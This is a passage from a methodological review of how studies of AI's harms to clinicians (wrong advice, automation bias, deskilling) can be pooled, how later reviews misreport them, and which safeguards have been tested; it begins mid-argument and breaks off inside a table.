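A random-effects analysis allows for those differences. It assumes that each study has its own true effect and that the true effects usually follow a bell curve. The variance of that curve is τ² (tau squared). Because the standard errors are equal here, τ² is the variance of the three results minus the part due to chance:

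τ² = 808.3 − 25 = 783.3, so τ = 28 points

The analyst adds τ² to each squared standard error and recalculates the weights. The weights are still equal, so the mean is still −28.3, but its standard error rises from 2.9 to 16.4 and the 95% confidence interval widens to [−60.5, 3.8].

When studies have different standard errors, adding τ² also changes their relative weights. In a fixed-effect analysis, a study with a standard error of 2 has 25 times the weight of a study with a standard error of 10, but with a τ² of 783 it has only about 1.1 times the weight. Small studies then influence the mean almost as much as large ones, which is a drawback if small studies tend to report larger harms.

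### What the mean tells a hospital

The interval from −60.5 to 3.8 describes uncertainty about the mean effect across all such settings, not the range of losses that individual hospitals might see. Deeks and colleagues warn that people often confuse the two. With 300 studies as scattered as these three, the interval would shrink to about three points either side of the mean, but the true effects in different hospitals would still differ by dozens of points.

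If the mean and τ were exactly right, 95% of settings would have effects within 1.96 × τ of the mean, or between −83 and 27 points. A prediction interval also allows for uncertainty in both numbers:

mean ± *t* × √(τ² + standard error of the mean²)

The multiplier *t* depends on the number of studies and is 4.3 for three. The resulting prediction interval is −168 to 111 points, which is impossible because accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points. Three studies are too few to predict the result of a fourth. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are about five studies or more. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* (Brini and Leung, 2026), a tutorial from the publisher of the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR), suggests at least ten studies, or a resampling method for fewer.

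The confidence interval also depends on a disputed choice of method. The usual formula treats the estimate of τ² as exact. Brini and Leung prefer the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, which allows for uncertainty in that estimate and would widen the interval to −99 to 42. Deeks and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which three trials all favour a treatment but differ in the size of the effect. They consider the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman interval probably too wide and the usual one probably too narrow, and they advise reviewers to compare the two.

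In this example, a hospital would learn more from the three separate results than from their mean. Wrong advice lowered accuracy in all three studies, by between 5 and 60 points, but no team observed a loss near the mean of 28. If the 60-point loss came from trainees grading mammograms and the 5-point loss from specialists examining wounds, a hospital could start with the study most like its own practice.

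I² would not help a hospital decide whether the studies' results differ enough to matter. Brini and Leung point out that it measures the proportion of the variation that is real, not how large the variation is. Three very large studies that found losses of 26, 28 and 31 points, each with a standard error of 0.3, would have an I² of about 99%, yet a hospital could treat their results as much the same.

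### Four results with no common quantity

Unlike the three invented teams, the best-known studies of harm measured different things, as the table shows. The table includes Qazi and colleagues' trial of planted errors, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

| Study | What the percentage measures | Compared with | AI during the test | Change in points |
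|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms that inexperienced radiologists graded correctly | Correct advice | On and wrong | −59.9 |
| Taib and colleagues | Cancers found, among those the AI missed | The same readers without AI | On, with the cancer unmarked | −32 |
| Qazi and colleagues | Marks for written reasoning | Unmodified AI advice | On and wrong in half the cases | −14.0 |
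| Budzyń and colleagues | Colonoscopies in which the doctor found an adenoma | The same centres before AI | Off | −6.0 |

The last column combines changes in accuracy, sensitivity, reasoning and adenoma detection, so its average, −28.0, does not measure a change in any of them. Using Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists instead of the inexperienced ones would change the average to −22.2. Other weights would give other averages between −60 and −6, which would be equally meaningless.

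Converting the results to a common scale does not solve the problem. In percentage points, reasoning marks fell about twice as much as adenoma detection. Relative to starting values, adenoma detection fell more, by 21% compared with 14% for the raw reasoning score. The adenoma detection rate started at 28.4%, so it could not have fallen by more than 28.4 points, and even a perfect endoscopist's rate would be far below 100% because many patients have no adenomas. Deeks and colleagues recommend standardised differences for studies that measure one outcome on different scales, but adenoma detection and written reasoning are different outcomes.

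The same decision could also move the four results in opposite directions. If a hospital bought more accurate software, its radiologists would see wrong advice less often, but its endoscopists might come to depend on the software more and do worse when it was off. A single average for "harm" could stay the same despite both changes.

Deeks and colleagues argue that meta-analysis, often criticised for mixing apples and oranges, can reasonably do so when the question is about fruit, as when a reviewer wants the average effect of a class of drugs. The equivalent question here would be whether AI ever harms a clinician's judgement in any way, which doesn't require an average. Reviewers could answer it by combining the studies' P values. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, another chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) accept this method even when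 outcomes differ. But the combined test shows only whether there is an effect in at least one study. A single convincing experiment on wrong AI advice could establish that without providing any evidence about deskilling.

These four studies therefore do not meet Cochrane's requirement for averaging results, which is that participants, interventions, comparisons and outcomes be "sufficiently similar to ensure an answer that is clinically meaningful".

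### Compared with what?

Even the studies of wrong advice are hard to pool, because they compare clinicians' performance with different baselines. The choice of baseline can change the apparent harm severalfold.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared each person's readings of X-rays before and after feedback. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points after wrong feedback and rose by 13.4 points after correct feedback. Comparing wrong feedback with correct feedback, as Dratsch and colleagues did, would have given a gap of about 18 points, assuming the two sets of X-rays were equally hard.

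Comparing wrong advice with correct advice, rather than with no software, can also make the harm look smaller. In the small autism experiment by Leroy and colleagues, accuracy with wrong suggestions was 22.5 points lower than with correct ones but 26.7 points lower than without the software.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* uses another comparison, hiding the AI's advice from some clinicians. It measures how often clinicians make the same wrong diagnosis as the AI, so a physician who rejected that diagnosis but made a different mistake would count as unharmed.

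Reviewers can sometimes pool studies that report different comparisons by going back to the raw data and calculating the same comparison for every study. They can't do this for the studies by Dratsch and colleagues and by Qazi and colleagues, because neither team measured how clinicians performed without AI.

### Error rates that researchers chose

In experiments with planted errors, the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong. Clinicians' net gain or loss in accuracy depends heavily on that error rate, so an average of overall accuracy across these experiments would partly reflect the rates researchers chose. Results from only the cases where the AI was wrong depend less on the error rate, although frequent errors may still make clinicians warier.

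Planting errors also weakens the usual interpretation of a random-effects mean. Brini and Leung describe the studies in a meta-analysis as a sample from a wider universe of possible studies. For a drug, that universe may roughly match the range of clinics that prescribe it, but studies with planted errors come from a universe of experiments, of which only a small part may resemble hospital practice.

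### Many readings, few clinicians

Reviewers need reliable standard errors to weight studies when pooling them. In reader studies, these are often too small because the same few people make all the decisions. A radiologist who follows the AI on one scan will probably follow it on others, so each further scan adds less information than a new radiologist would.

Statisticians correct for this with a design effect:

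design effect = 1 + (readings per clinician − 1) × correlation between a clinician's readings

Suppose 12 radiologists each read 120 scans, and the correlation between readings by the same radiologist is only 0.05. The design effect is about 7, so the 1,440 readings carry as much information as about 207 independent ones. If the researchers ignore the correlation, a fixed-effect meta-analysis gives their study about seven times the weight it should have.

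*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses four experiments, including one in which twelve radiologists judged 120 knee scans, half of them with an explanation from a simulated AI. It reports that specialists' final answers matched the explained advice 70% of the time, with a 95% interval of 69% to 71%. But at most 720 decisions were made with an explanation, and even if all of them were independent, the interval would be roughly 67% to 73%. The published interval is therefore too narrow, and any reviewer who used it would give the study far too much weight.

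The data include repeated readings of the same cases as well as repeated readings by the same readers. All 27 radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues saw the same 12 wrongly graded mammograms. Recruiting 100 more radiologists would improve the estimate for those 12 images but add little information about other mammograms.

### Missing variances

Some papers give an effect without a usable standard error, though reviewers can often calculate one. If a paper reports a fall of 20 points with a P value of 0.01, the standard error is about 20/2.58, or 7.8 points. If it reports only "P < 0.05", the standard error could be anything up to about 10, and reviewers would largely have to guess how much weight to give the study. Taib and colleagues' main result is the difference between two medians across ten readers, which reviewers would have to convert before using it in a standard meta-analysis.

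Studies that test the same clinicians twice are also hard to pool because papers often omit the correlation between the clinicians' first and second scores, which affects the standard error of the change. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance of the change is a fifth of what it would be if the scores were unrelated. A reviewer who guesses the correlation wrongly could give the study five times too much weight, or a fifth of what it should have.

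McKenzie and Brennan consider incomplete reporting a legitimate reason not to do a meta-analysis. When reviewers have the effects but cannot recover their variances, they can still report the median and range of the effects. This summary gives equal weight to a study of seven clinicians and a study of 274, but it does show how widely the effects vary.

### Bias does not average out

Before-and-after comparisons have a more serious weakness, because anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of AI or hide one. This is the main problem with the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies.

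Pooling more studies of this kind would reduce chance error but not bias, so it could make a false finding of harm look more certain. Suppose AI has no effect on unaided skill, but hospitals tend to adopt it while they are clearing waiting lists, and the change in patients lowers adenoma detection by three percentage points. Ten studies, each about as precise as the Polish one, would give a pooled change of about −3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.4 to −1.6. This would appear to establish harm even though the AI had caused none.

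A random-effects analysis doesn't correct this either. Deeks and colleagues explain that its mean is right only if overestimates and underestimates cancel out, which they consider unlikely. In colonoscopy, improvement with practice would hide deskilling and a shift to lower-risk patients would look like it, but nobody has reason to think the two effects are equal.

Reviewers can assess these problems with ROBINS-I, a standard risk-of-bias tool for non-randomised studies. It covers confounding (other differences between the groups that could explain the result) and how researchers selected participants and measured outcomes. Brini and Leung recommend planning a second analysis that leaves out the studies at high risk of bias, to see whether the effect remains. Requiring a comparison group of doctors who never used AI would leave no studies of deskilling in colonoscopy.

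### Papers with no estimate

Much of the literature on deskilling has no measurements of skill loss to average. This includes the 22 papers in Natali and colleagues' systematic review and the surveys of clinicians' fears. These papers can still suggest mechanisms and skills for researchers to test, but citing them alongside experiments can make the evidence look larger than it is. Sánchez avoided this by not accepting commentaries or editorials as data and by using other reviews only to find the original studies.

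### One set of decisions, many measures of reliance

Even researchers who all study reliance on AI have not agreed on how to measure it. Campagner and colleagues list 12 existing measures and then propose a framework of 14, some of which are existing ones renamed.

A hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no decisions shows how much the choice matters. A clinician gets 70 right alone, then sees AI advice that is wrong in 20 cases. The clinician was right at first in 12 of those 20, and switches to the wrong answer in four. The other eight were already wrong and stay wrong. In the 80 cases where the AI is right, the clinician was wrong at first in 22 and corrects ten. The clinician ends with 76 right answers.

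| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | Final answers that match the AI / all decisions | 80% |
| Agreement with wrong advice | Final answers that match wrong advice / all wrong advice | 60% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements | 41% |
| Harmful switches among correct first answers | Correct first answers lost / correct first answers that met wrong advice | 33% |
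| Harmful switches among all decisions | Correct first answers lost / all decisions | 4% |
| Campagner and colleagues' automation bias | Odds of a harmful switch / odds of resisting wrong advice | 0.48 |

A researcher could report that this one clinician followed wrong advice 60%, 33% or 4% of the time. Under Campagner and colleagues' rule, the 4% figure would not be a significant sign of automation bias, because 0.04 is below 1.

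Two of the 12 existing measures are both called "appropriate reliance". One is the share of correct advice that the clinician ends up agreeing with, which is 85% here. The other is the number of beneficial switches divided by all decisions, which is 10%. Campagner and colleagues define a third version that also depends on whether the clinician's confidence rose or fell, and it could be anywhere from 18% to 84% for these decisions. They also equate their "deference strength" with the switch fraction, but they divide the 14 switches by all recommendations instead of by the initial disagreements, which gives 14% instead of 41%.

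*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) bases appropriate reliance on people's "ability to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice", which is closer to what hospitals need to know. But it counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance, even if the clinician was already wrong before seeing the advice.

The same disagreement appears with real clinicians. Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to experiments with endoscopy videos, X-rays, heart traces and knee scans. Final agreement with the AI was highest for endoscopy (81%) and lower for X-rays (72%). But the AI seems to have changed more minds in the X-ray experiment than in any other, because agreement rose most there after clinicians saw the advice. Many of the endoscopists had agreed with the AI before they saw its advice. The paper calls automation bias "particularly high" for heart traces, where the measure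 was 0.30. By the paper's definition, that means clinicians resisted wrong advice roughly three times as often as they gave in to it.

Ratings of trust cannot replace any of these measures. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

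### The case for pooling anyway

Brini and Leung think researchers give up on meta-analysis too easily. They argue that requiring studies to be perfectly similar would make meta-analysis impossible, and that random-effects models are designed to average studies with different true effects. For example, a review of telehealth for chronic disease could combine studies of diabetes and chronic lung disease to estimate the general effect of telehealth, then compare the two diseases in subgroups. They especially object to researchers calculating I², finding it high and discarding the average.

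Other guidance differs, at least in emphasis. *Methodological Standards for Conducting High-Quality Systematic Reviews* tells researchers to use narrative synthesis when interventions, populations, outcomes or designs differ substantially. McKenzie and Brennan are closer to Brini and Leung. They point out that studies too diverse to average are also too diverse to combine in other ways, including by stating that "most studies found harm".

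Brini and Leung are right about studies that measure the same quantity. If several experiments all measure how much accuracy clinicians lose on wrongly advised cases compared with working unaided, an I² of 97% is a reason to investigate what makes the loss larger or smaller rather than discard the studies. Reviewers could compare trainees with specialists, or wrong marks with missing ones, though the usual advice is to have at least ten studies for each characteristic tested.

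The argument does not extend to the four results compared earlier. In the telehealth example, the disease varies but the intervention and the outcome can stay the same. Mammogram grades and unaided adenoma detection differ in the outcome, the comparison and whether the AI is running. Brini and Leung say that the decision to pool should rest on clinical meaningfulness, and an average of these results would not be clinically meaningful. They also accept that no statistical model can repair a flaw in a study's design.

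Even when studies measure an outcome in the same unit, pooling them may not give an informative result. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of how long clinicians took when using a language model. The mean difference was 0.4 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower.

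### What reviewers could pool now

The best candidates for pooling are image-reading experiments in which clinicians answer before and after seeing AI advice and the researchers report results for wrong advice separately. Reviewers could pool the share of correct first answers that clinicians abandon when the AI is wrong, so every study would have the same denominator. Cabitza and colleagues have done this for six experiments that shared a protocol. Adding experiments by independent teams would show whether their result holds elsewhere, although some teams would probably have to supply unpublished counts.

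The pool would be small. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice, but some of those reported trust, confidence or perceived usefulness, which belong in separate analyses. Studies of missing marks should also form their own subgroup, since clinicians may react differently to a missing mark than to a wrong one. An average across all the image-reading tasks would still poorly predict the effect at any one hospital, so the spread of results would be more useful. People also sometimes change their answers on a second look without any AI, and pooling more studies could not separate this from the AI's effect unless some had a control group.

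Studies of deskilling are not ready to be pooled. The odds ratio was 0.69 for finding adenomas in the Polish study and 0.93 for finding larger polyps among the experienced Norwegian endoscopists. A fixed-effect analysis of the two gives 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), which looks like evidence of deskilling, but the usual random-effects analysis gives 0.81 (0.61 to 1.09), which does not. The apparent conclusion therefore depends on the choice of model, and neither average has a clear meaning, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

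### A sound synthesis without an average

About a third of reviews of health interventions contain no meta-analysis, according to *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews* (Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020). Many of these reviews describe their method as "narrative synthesis" with little further explanation. Campbell and colleagues wrote the nine-item SWiM guideline to make such reviews easier to check. It covers how reviewers group the studies, what measure they use, how they combine and display the results, and what limits the conclusions.

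For AI harms, how the studies are grouped matters most. Reviewers who followed SWiM might put studies of wrong advice, missed findings, reasoning scores and unaided skill in separate groups and explain why. Within each group, they would convert results to one measure where possible and list every estimate with its comparison, number of clinicians and risk of bias. If they gave some studies more prominence, such as randomised trials, they would state and justify the rule for doing so. These steps make it harder to lead with the most alarming result and mention the others in passing.

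SWiM is a reporting guideline, so a review can follow it and still reach a bad conclusion. It also covers only quantitative effects, so the interviews in Natali and colleagues' review would need a different guideline.

Campbell and colleagues also ask reviewers to say how certain each finding is, and name GRADE as the most widely used system. Reviewers using it consider the precision of the result, the consistency of the studies, their risk of bias, how directly they address the question, and whether negative results may have gone unpublished. They rate each outcome separately, so a review of all three harms would need at least three ratings.

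The GRADE ratings would probably differ. Reviewers would mark down most randomised experiments on wrong advice because these used test cases with no patient at risk, which makes them indirect evidence about hospitals. Before-and-after studies of deskilling usually start with a low rating, and the conflicting results from Poland and Norway would lower it further. Sánchez's label "demonstrated" also allows a strong claim to rest on one small trial, which GRADE makes harder.

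### Why counting studies misleads

When reviewers have no average to report, they often count how many studies found an effect and how many did not. McKenzie and Brennan call this unacceptable if the count depends on statistical significance, because a study too small to detect a harm then counts as evidence against it.

Counting significant results, as Vasey and colleagues did, can hide a real harm. Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy in every hospital, but each experiment is so small that it has only a 30% chance of a significant result. About three out of ten experiments would report harm, and a reader might conclude that harm is unusual. Adding experiments would make the count more misleading, because the chance that most of them report harm falls from about 5% with ten experiments to far below 1% with 50.

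The denominator can also be misleading. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, reports that 10 of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases. The other 47 did not necessarily look for over-reliance, and any study that never gave clinicians wrong advice had little opportunity to observe it.

Reviewers can more safely count how many results point towards harm or benefit, whether or not they are significant, than count only the significant ones. They can then use a sign test to calculate how likely a split at least that uneven would be if there were no effect. The test is weak because it ignores the size of the effects and of the studies. All four studies that Goddard pooled pointed towards harm, but the sign test gives a P value of 0.125, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Goddard's meta-analysis of the same studies also used the size of the effects, and its confidence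 interval ruled out the possibility of no effect.

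## Do the reviews report their evidence accurately?

The two most recent reviews of harm, by Heudel and colleagues and by Sánchez, report most of their main results correctly, but both make claims that the original studies do not support. The more serious errors are in Heudel and colleagues' review, *AI in medicine*, and later papers have repeated some of them.

### An observational study described as a trial

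Heudel and colleagues write in their abstract that a "multicenter randomized trial" found a fall in unaided adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%. The percentages are right, but Budzyń and colleagues, who ran the study, call it a "retrospective, observational study" and identify it as observational in the title. The mistake is understandable because the four Polish centres were taking part in a randomised trial called ACCEPT, but Budzyń and colleagues compared patients seen before and after the software arrived, without randomising them to either period.

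Calling the Polish study randomised matters because randomisation would have dealt with the main doubts about its result. A reader who thinks the study was randomised has little reason to ask whether the later patients were younger or the clinics busier. A reviewer using GRADE would also start its evidence at "high" certainty instead of "low".

Heudel and colleagues add that detection "remained stable with AI assistance (25.3%)". But that is also lower than the rate before AI, so "did not fall significantly" would be more accurate. "Stable" makes the case for deskilling look stronger than it is, because a change in patients could explain lower detection both with and without AI.

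The title also calls the paper a scoping review, but the abstract describes a narrative one. It is therefore unclear whether the examples in the abstract are typical of the evidence or the most striking part of it.

### 30% of participants or 7% of estimates

Heudel and colleagues write that in web-based pathology tasks "over 30% of participants reversed correct initial diagnoses" after incorrect AI suggestions under time constraints. This description fits the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%) were reversals of this kind. Heudel and colleagues are unlikely to mean a different experiment, because Rosbach and colleagues believed theirs was the first systematic study of automation bias in pathology.

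The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because one counts people and the other counts estimates. Each participant made ten estimates against a countdown, and 19 of those 280 estimates were reversals. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse a correct answer each time, the share of participants who did so at least once would have been:

1 − (1 − 19/280)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

The figure of "over 30% of participants" could be true, or even an underestimate, but Rosbach and colleagues' results do not confirm it because they give the number of reversals, not the number of participants who made them. Readers could also easily misread the sentence as saying that pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis about one time in three.

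Two other details do conflict with the original. The participants were estimating a percentage, not making a diagnosis. The mention of time constraints suggests that time pressure made reversals common, but reversals were just as frequent without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that automation bias did not appear to be the main bias in their experiment. The pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the AI was right.

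Another pathology study does report a figure of about 30%, but it means nearly the opposite. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists diagnose 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without AI. The pathologists disagreed with the AI on 32% of slides, and in around 30% of those disagreements they were correcting its mistake.

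Reversals on the most serious cases were rare in that study. The pathologists made 312 AI-assisted readings of slides that contained invasive cancer and missed the cancer in 35. The AI was also wrong in 19 of those 35, and in five of the 19 (1.6% of the 312 readings) the pathologist had found the cancer when working without it. On the same slides, pathologists found 82.7% of cancers without AI and 88.8% with it.

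### Mammogram recalls and cytology laboratories

The source of another figure is unclear. Heudel and colleagues write that wrong AI prompts increased false-positive recalls "by up to 12%" among 27 breast radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues also studied 27 radiologists, but their main results are the shares of mammograms graded correctly and do not include a 12% rise in recalls. Their study did include 12 mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion, though the matching number may be a coincidence. The 12% figure could also come from a secondary analysis, so it is unverified but not necessarily false.

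Even if the figure is right, it is ambiguous, because a 12% rise from a recall rate of 10% could mean a new rate of 11.2% or 22%. It also makes the harm seem milder than the main results do. In those results, even very experienced radiologists were far less accurate when given wrong suggestions, so not all the errors in the abstract exaggerate the harm.

The cytology example has a different problem, because AI did not cause the lost work. Heudel and colleagues acknowledge that Britain's laboratories lost 80–85% of their cases to a new screening test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer. But this is the abstract's only concrete example of clinicians losing opportunities to practise, and they conclude that empirical studies show AI can reduce such opportunities.

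The number of laboratories also fell, from 45 to 8. About 18% of the laboratories remained to handle 15–20% of the cases, so the average laboratory probably sees about as many cases as before. The damage to training would come mainly from having fewer places to train, and AI would not be expected to reduce practice in that way.

### What Heudel and colleagues can still conclude

Wrong AI output can mislead clinicians, including experienced ones. This conclusion still holds after all these corrections, because the mammography and pathology experiments both support it. Reviews can also fairly report that unaided adenoma detection fell after four centres adopted AI, as long as they say the study was observational.

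The claim that evidence of deskilling is "consistent across specialties" is unsupported, because only the colonoscopy study tested clinicians without AI after they had worked with it, and later colonoscopy results conflict. Heudel and colleagues covered work published up to August 2025, so they could not have included the Norwegian trial of 2026, and they do describe the evidence as scarce.

### The "only" randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning

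Sánchez describes the Polish study correctly and traced every number found in another review back to the original publication before using it. However, the abstract wrongly calls the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues the "only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning". One of Sánchez's nine main studies, by Qazi and colleagues, also randomly assigned physicians and marked their reasoning on written cases.

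Sánchez probably meant the only trial comparing physicians who had a language model with physicians who did not, since everyone in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had one. Whether that claim was true depends on which studies the review could include. Sánchez last searched on 20 August 2026, accepted no preprints and included only physicians and physicians in training. These rules exclude the Kenyan trial, whose clinicians were not physicians. They would allow the Spanish study of simulated consultations if a journal had published it by the search date. The trial by Everett and colleagues is less clear, because all its physicians eventually used the model, but it compared their answers before and after they saw the AI's analysis.

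Sánchez kept only the strongest source for each point and might have deliberately left out a second trial, so this method could not have established that a trial was the only one. Sánchez explains in the methods section that statements about the literature refer only to what the search retrieved, but people who read only the abstract will not see this.

The word "only" matters because Sánchez contrasts detection tasks, where AI helped, with open-ended reasoning, where it did not. But physicians did better with a language model in both the Spanish study and the trial by Everett and colleagues, so the contrast is weaker than the abstract suggests. The null result from Goh and colleagues still holds for GPT-4 in 2023.

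A similar gap affects deskilling, for which Sánchez found direct evidence in only one study. The review omits the Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed unaided detection for three years and found no decline. That study appeared in 2025, well before the search ended, and seems to meet the inclusion criteria. Including it would not have ruled out deskilling, but it would have given readers a contrary result.

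### Opinion and theory among the evidence

The reviews differ in how clearly they separate measurements from arguments. The 22 papers in the systematic review by Natali and colleagues include essays and opinion pieces but no experiment on unaided performance. That is reasonable for a study of what people worry about, and Natali and colleagues acknowledge the lack of systematic evidence on how, when and for whom deskilling occurs. Vaishya and Vaish, however, misleadingly cite the review as evidence that deskilling happens, saying that it and the review by Heudel and colleagues "synthesized emerging empirical evidence of AI-related deskilling".

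Heudel and colleagues drew on empirical studies, randomised trials and theoretical analyses, but their abstract doesn't say how many of each. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 systematic review, is clearer about the kind of evidence it cites. It lists eight papers under the heading "Fear of skill erosion", so readers can tell that they are cited for the concern that AI may erode physicians' skills, not as eight observations of skill loss.

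Theoretical papers can also cite each other as support. In *Deskilling dilemma* (2026), El Tarhouny and Farghaly argue that the risk of deskilling among current clinicians is "considerably high". The philosophical paper *Ontological deskilling* cites them, along with Heudel and colleagues and Natali and colleagues, in its account of what deskilling is. In one place it cites four references for a list of explanations for deskilling, including the GPT-4 trial, which did not measure whether anyone lost skill.

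Sánchez publishes the grades, their definitions and the sources together, which makes this kind of slippage easier to spot, including in Sánchez's own review. About 11 of the review's roughly 50 references report its nine main studies, and most of the others supply theory, methods, law or background. Sánchez grades as a "signal" the claim that explanations added after a prediction can raise trust without helping clinicians tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Sánchez bases this grade on a "conceptual and empirical critique", not on one of the nine studies. Under the review's definitions, a signal needs a supporting study, so without one the claim should be graded as a "hypothesis".

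### How one study can look like many

The reviews by Heudel and colleagues and by Sánchez together cite five studies, with 128 clinicians in total, as their main evidence that AI harms clinicians' performance. Two of the five appear in both reviews.

| Study | Clinicians | Main example in Heudel and colleagues | Main study in Sánchez | Tested unaided skill after AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
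| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 | Apparently | No | No |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 | No | Yes | No |

Other reviews overlap less. For example, the reviews by Vasey and colleagues and by Jackson and colleagues have no studies in common. Agreement between such reviews is stronger evidence than agreement between reviews that share studies.

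The citations of the Polish result are the most misleading. Seven of the later publications discussed in this section cite it, including both reviews and the introduction to the Norwegian trial, but repeated citation adds no evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the change is still −10.5 to −1.6 points. Pooling seven separate studies of the same size, each finding a fall of 6.0 points, would narrow it to −7.7 to −4.3. If a change in patients caused the fall, all seven papers repeat the same mistake.

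Papers can also credit a result to a source that did not produce it. Rosbach and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera for the estimate that wrong computer advice makes a wrong decision 26% more likely. That number comes from Goddard's meta-analysis of four studies, and Lyell and Coiera did not pool any results. A reader who sees the figure credited to both could easily think that two teams had calculated it.

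### From one abstract to later papers

The idea that researchers have found deskilling in several specialties has spread further than the mistake about randomisation. In their October 2026 editorial, Vaishya and Vaish cite only Heudel and colleagues for the findings in radiology, pathology and colonoscopy, and call the pattern "consistent with skill atrophy". In the radiology and pathology studies, people made the errors while looking at AI output, so those errors are not evidence of atrophy.

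The editorial also turns a cautious statement into a firm one. *AI in medicine* lists among its highlights that "performance may drop when AI is removed", but Vaishya and Vaish write that the review "documented performance decrements when AI support was withdrawn". The Polish centres had not withdrawn AI support, and researchers in the Norwegian trial, who did withdraw it, found no clear loss of performance.

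An online research catalogue goes further in its entry on Heudel's review, listing the 12% and 30% figures as "concrete deskilling evidence". It shortens the second to ">30% diagnostic reversals", omitting that the 30% referred to participants. An April 2026 article in the trade magazine The Pathologist calls deskilling a "convergent finding" across the same three specialties. The claim may have arisen independently, but the pathology and mammography experiments do not support it.

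Other papers describe the colonoscopy evidence correctly. Zhou lists the Polish study as retrospective and observational, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 comment, calls it observational and advises caution. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy*, a September 2026 review, says that the studies are inconsistent, with one observational study suggesting lower unaided detection and a prospective trial finding neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

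## Which safeguards have been tested?

Researchers have tested AI explanations many times and withholding doubtful advice a few times. Neither reliably protects clinicians when the AI is wrong. Researchers know much less about whether training clinicians helps, or whether having them judge a case before seeing the AI's answer does. The argument for scheduled practice without AI is largely theoretical. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 study of published reviews, found that the reviews generally offer remedies as recommendations or design principles, without assessing how well they work. Four of the reviews proposed education or training, two human oversight and one explainable AI.

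### Explanations

In a randomised experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and a team at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous difficulty in breathing. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was causing it. They read two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half also saw image-based explanations, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model.

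AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A biased model cut their accuracy to 61.7%, or 63.9% with explanations, while a standard model raised it to 75.9%, or 77.4% with explanations.

The explanations therefore recovered about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations could have recovered more than half of the loss or slightly increased it. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. For example, a highlighted patch of lung shows where the model found something but not whether it was a sign of pneumonia. Two thirds of the participants did not know that an AI model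 could be systematically biased.

The evidence for explanations from later studies is not much stronger. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its prediction, then with an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was about seven more correct answers out of 875, and it could have come from seeing the same scans a third time. Another of the eight compared three kinds of explanation in 118 people and found clear differences in understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them catch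 a mistake.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The same review lists that experiment among three it links to over-reliance or related biases, so explanations may help on average and still mislead some people. Jackson and colleagues also warn that explanations can raise trust in incorrect recommendations.

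Language models can also explain their answers with citations that the physician can read. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answer and rated whether its citations supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but their response to the advice depended heavily on how they rated the citations.

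| Physician's rating of the citations | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
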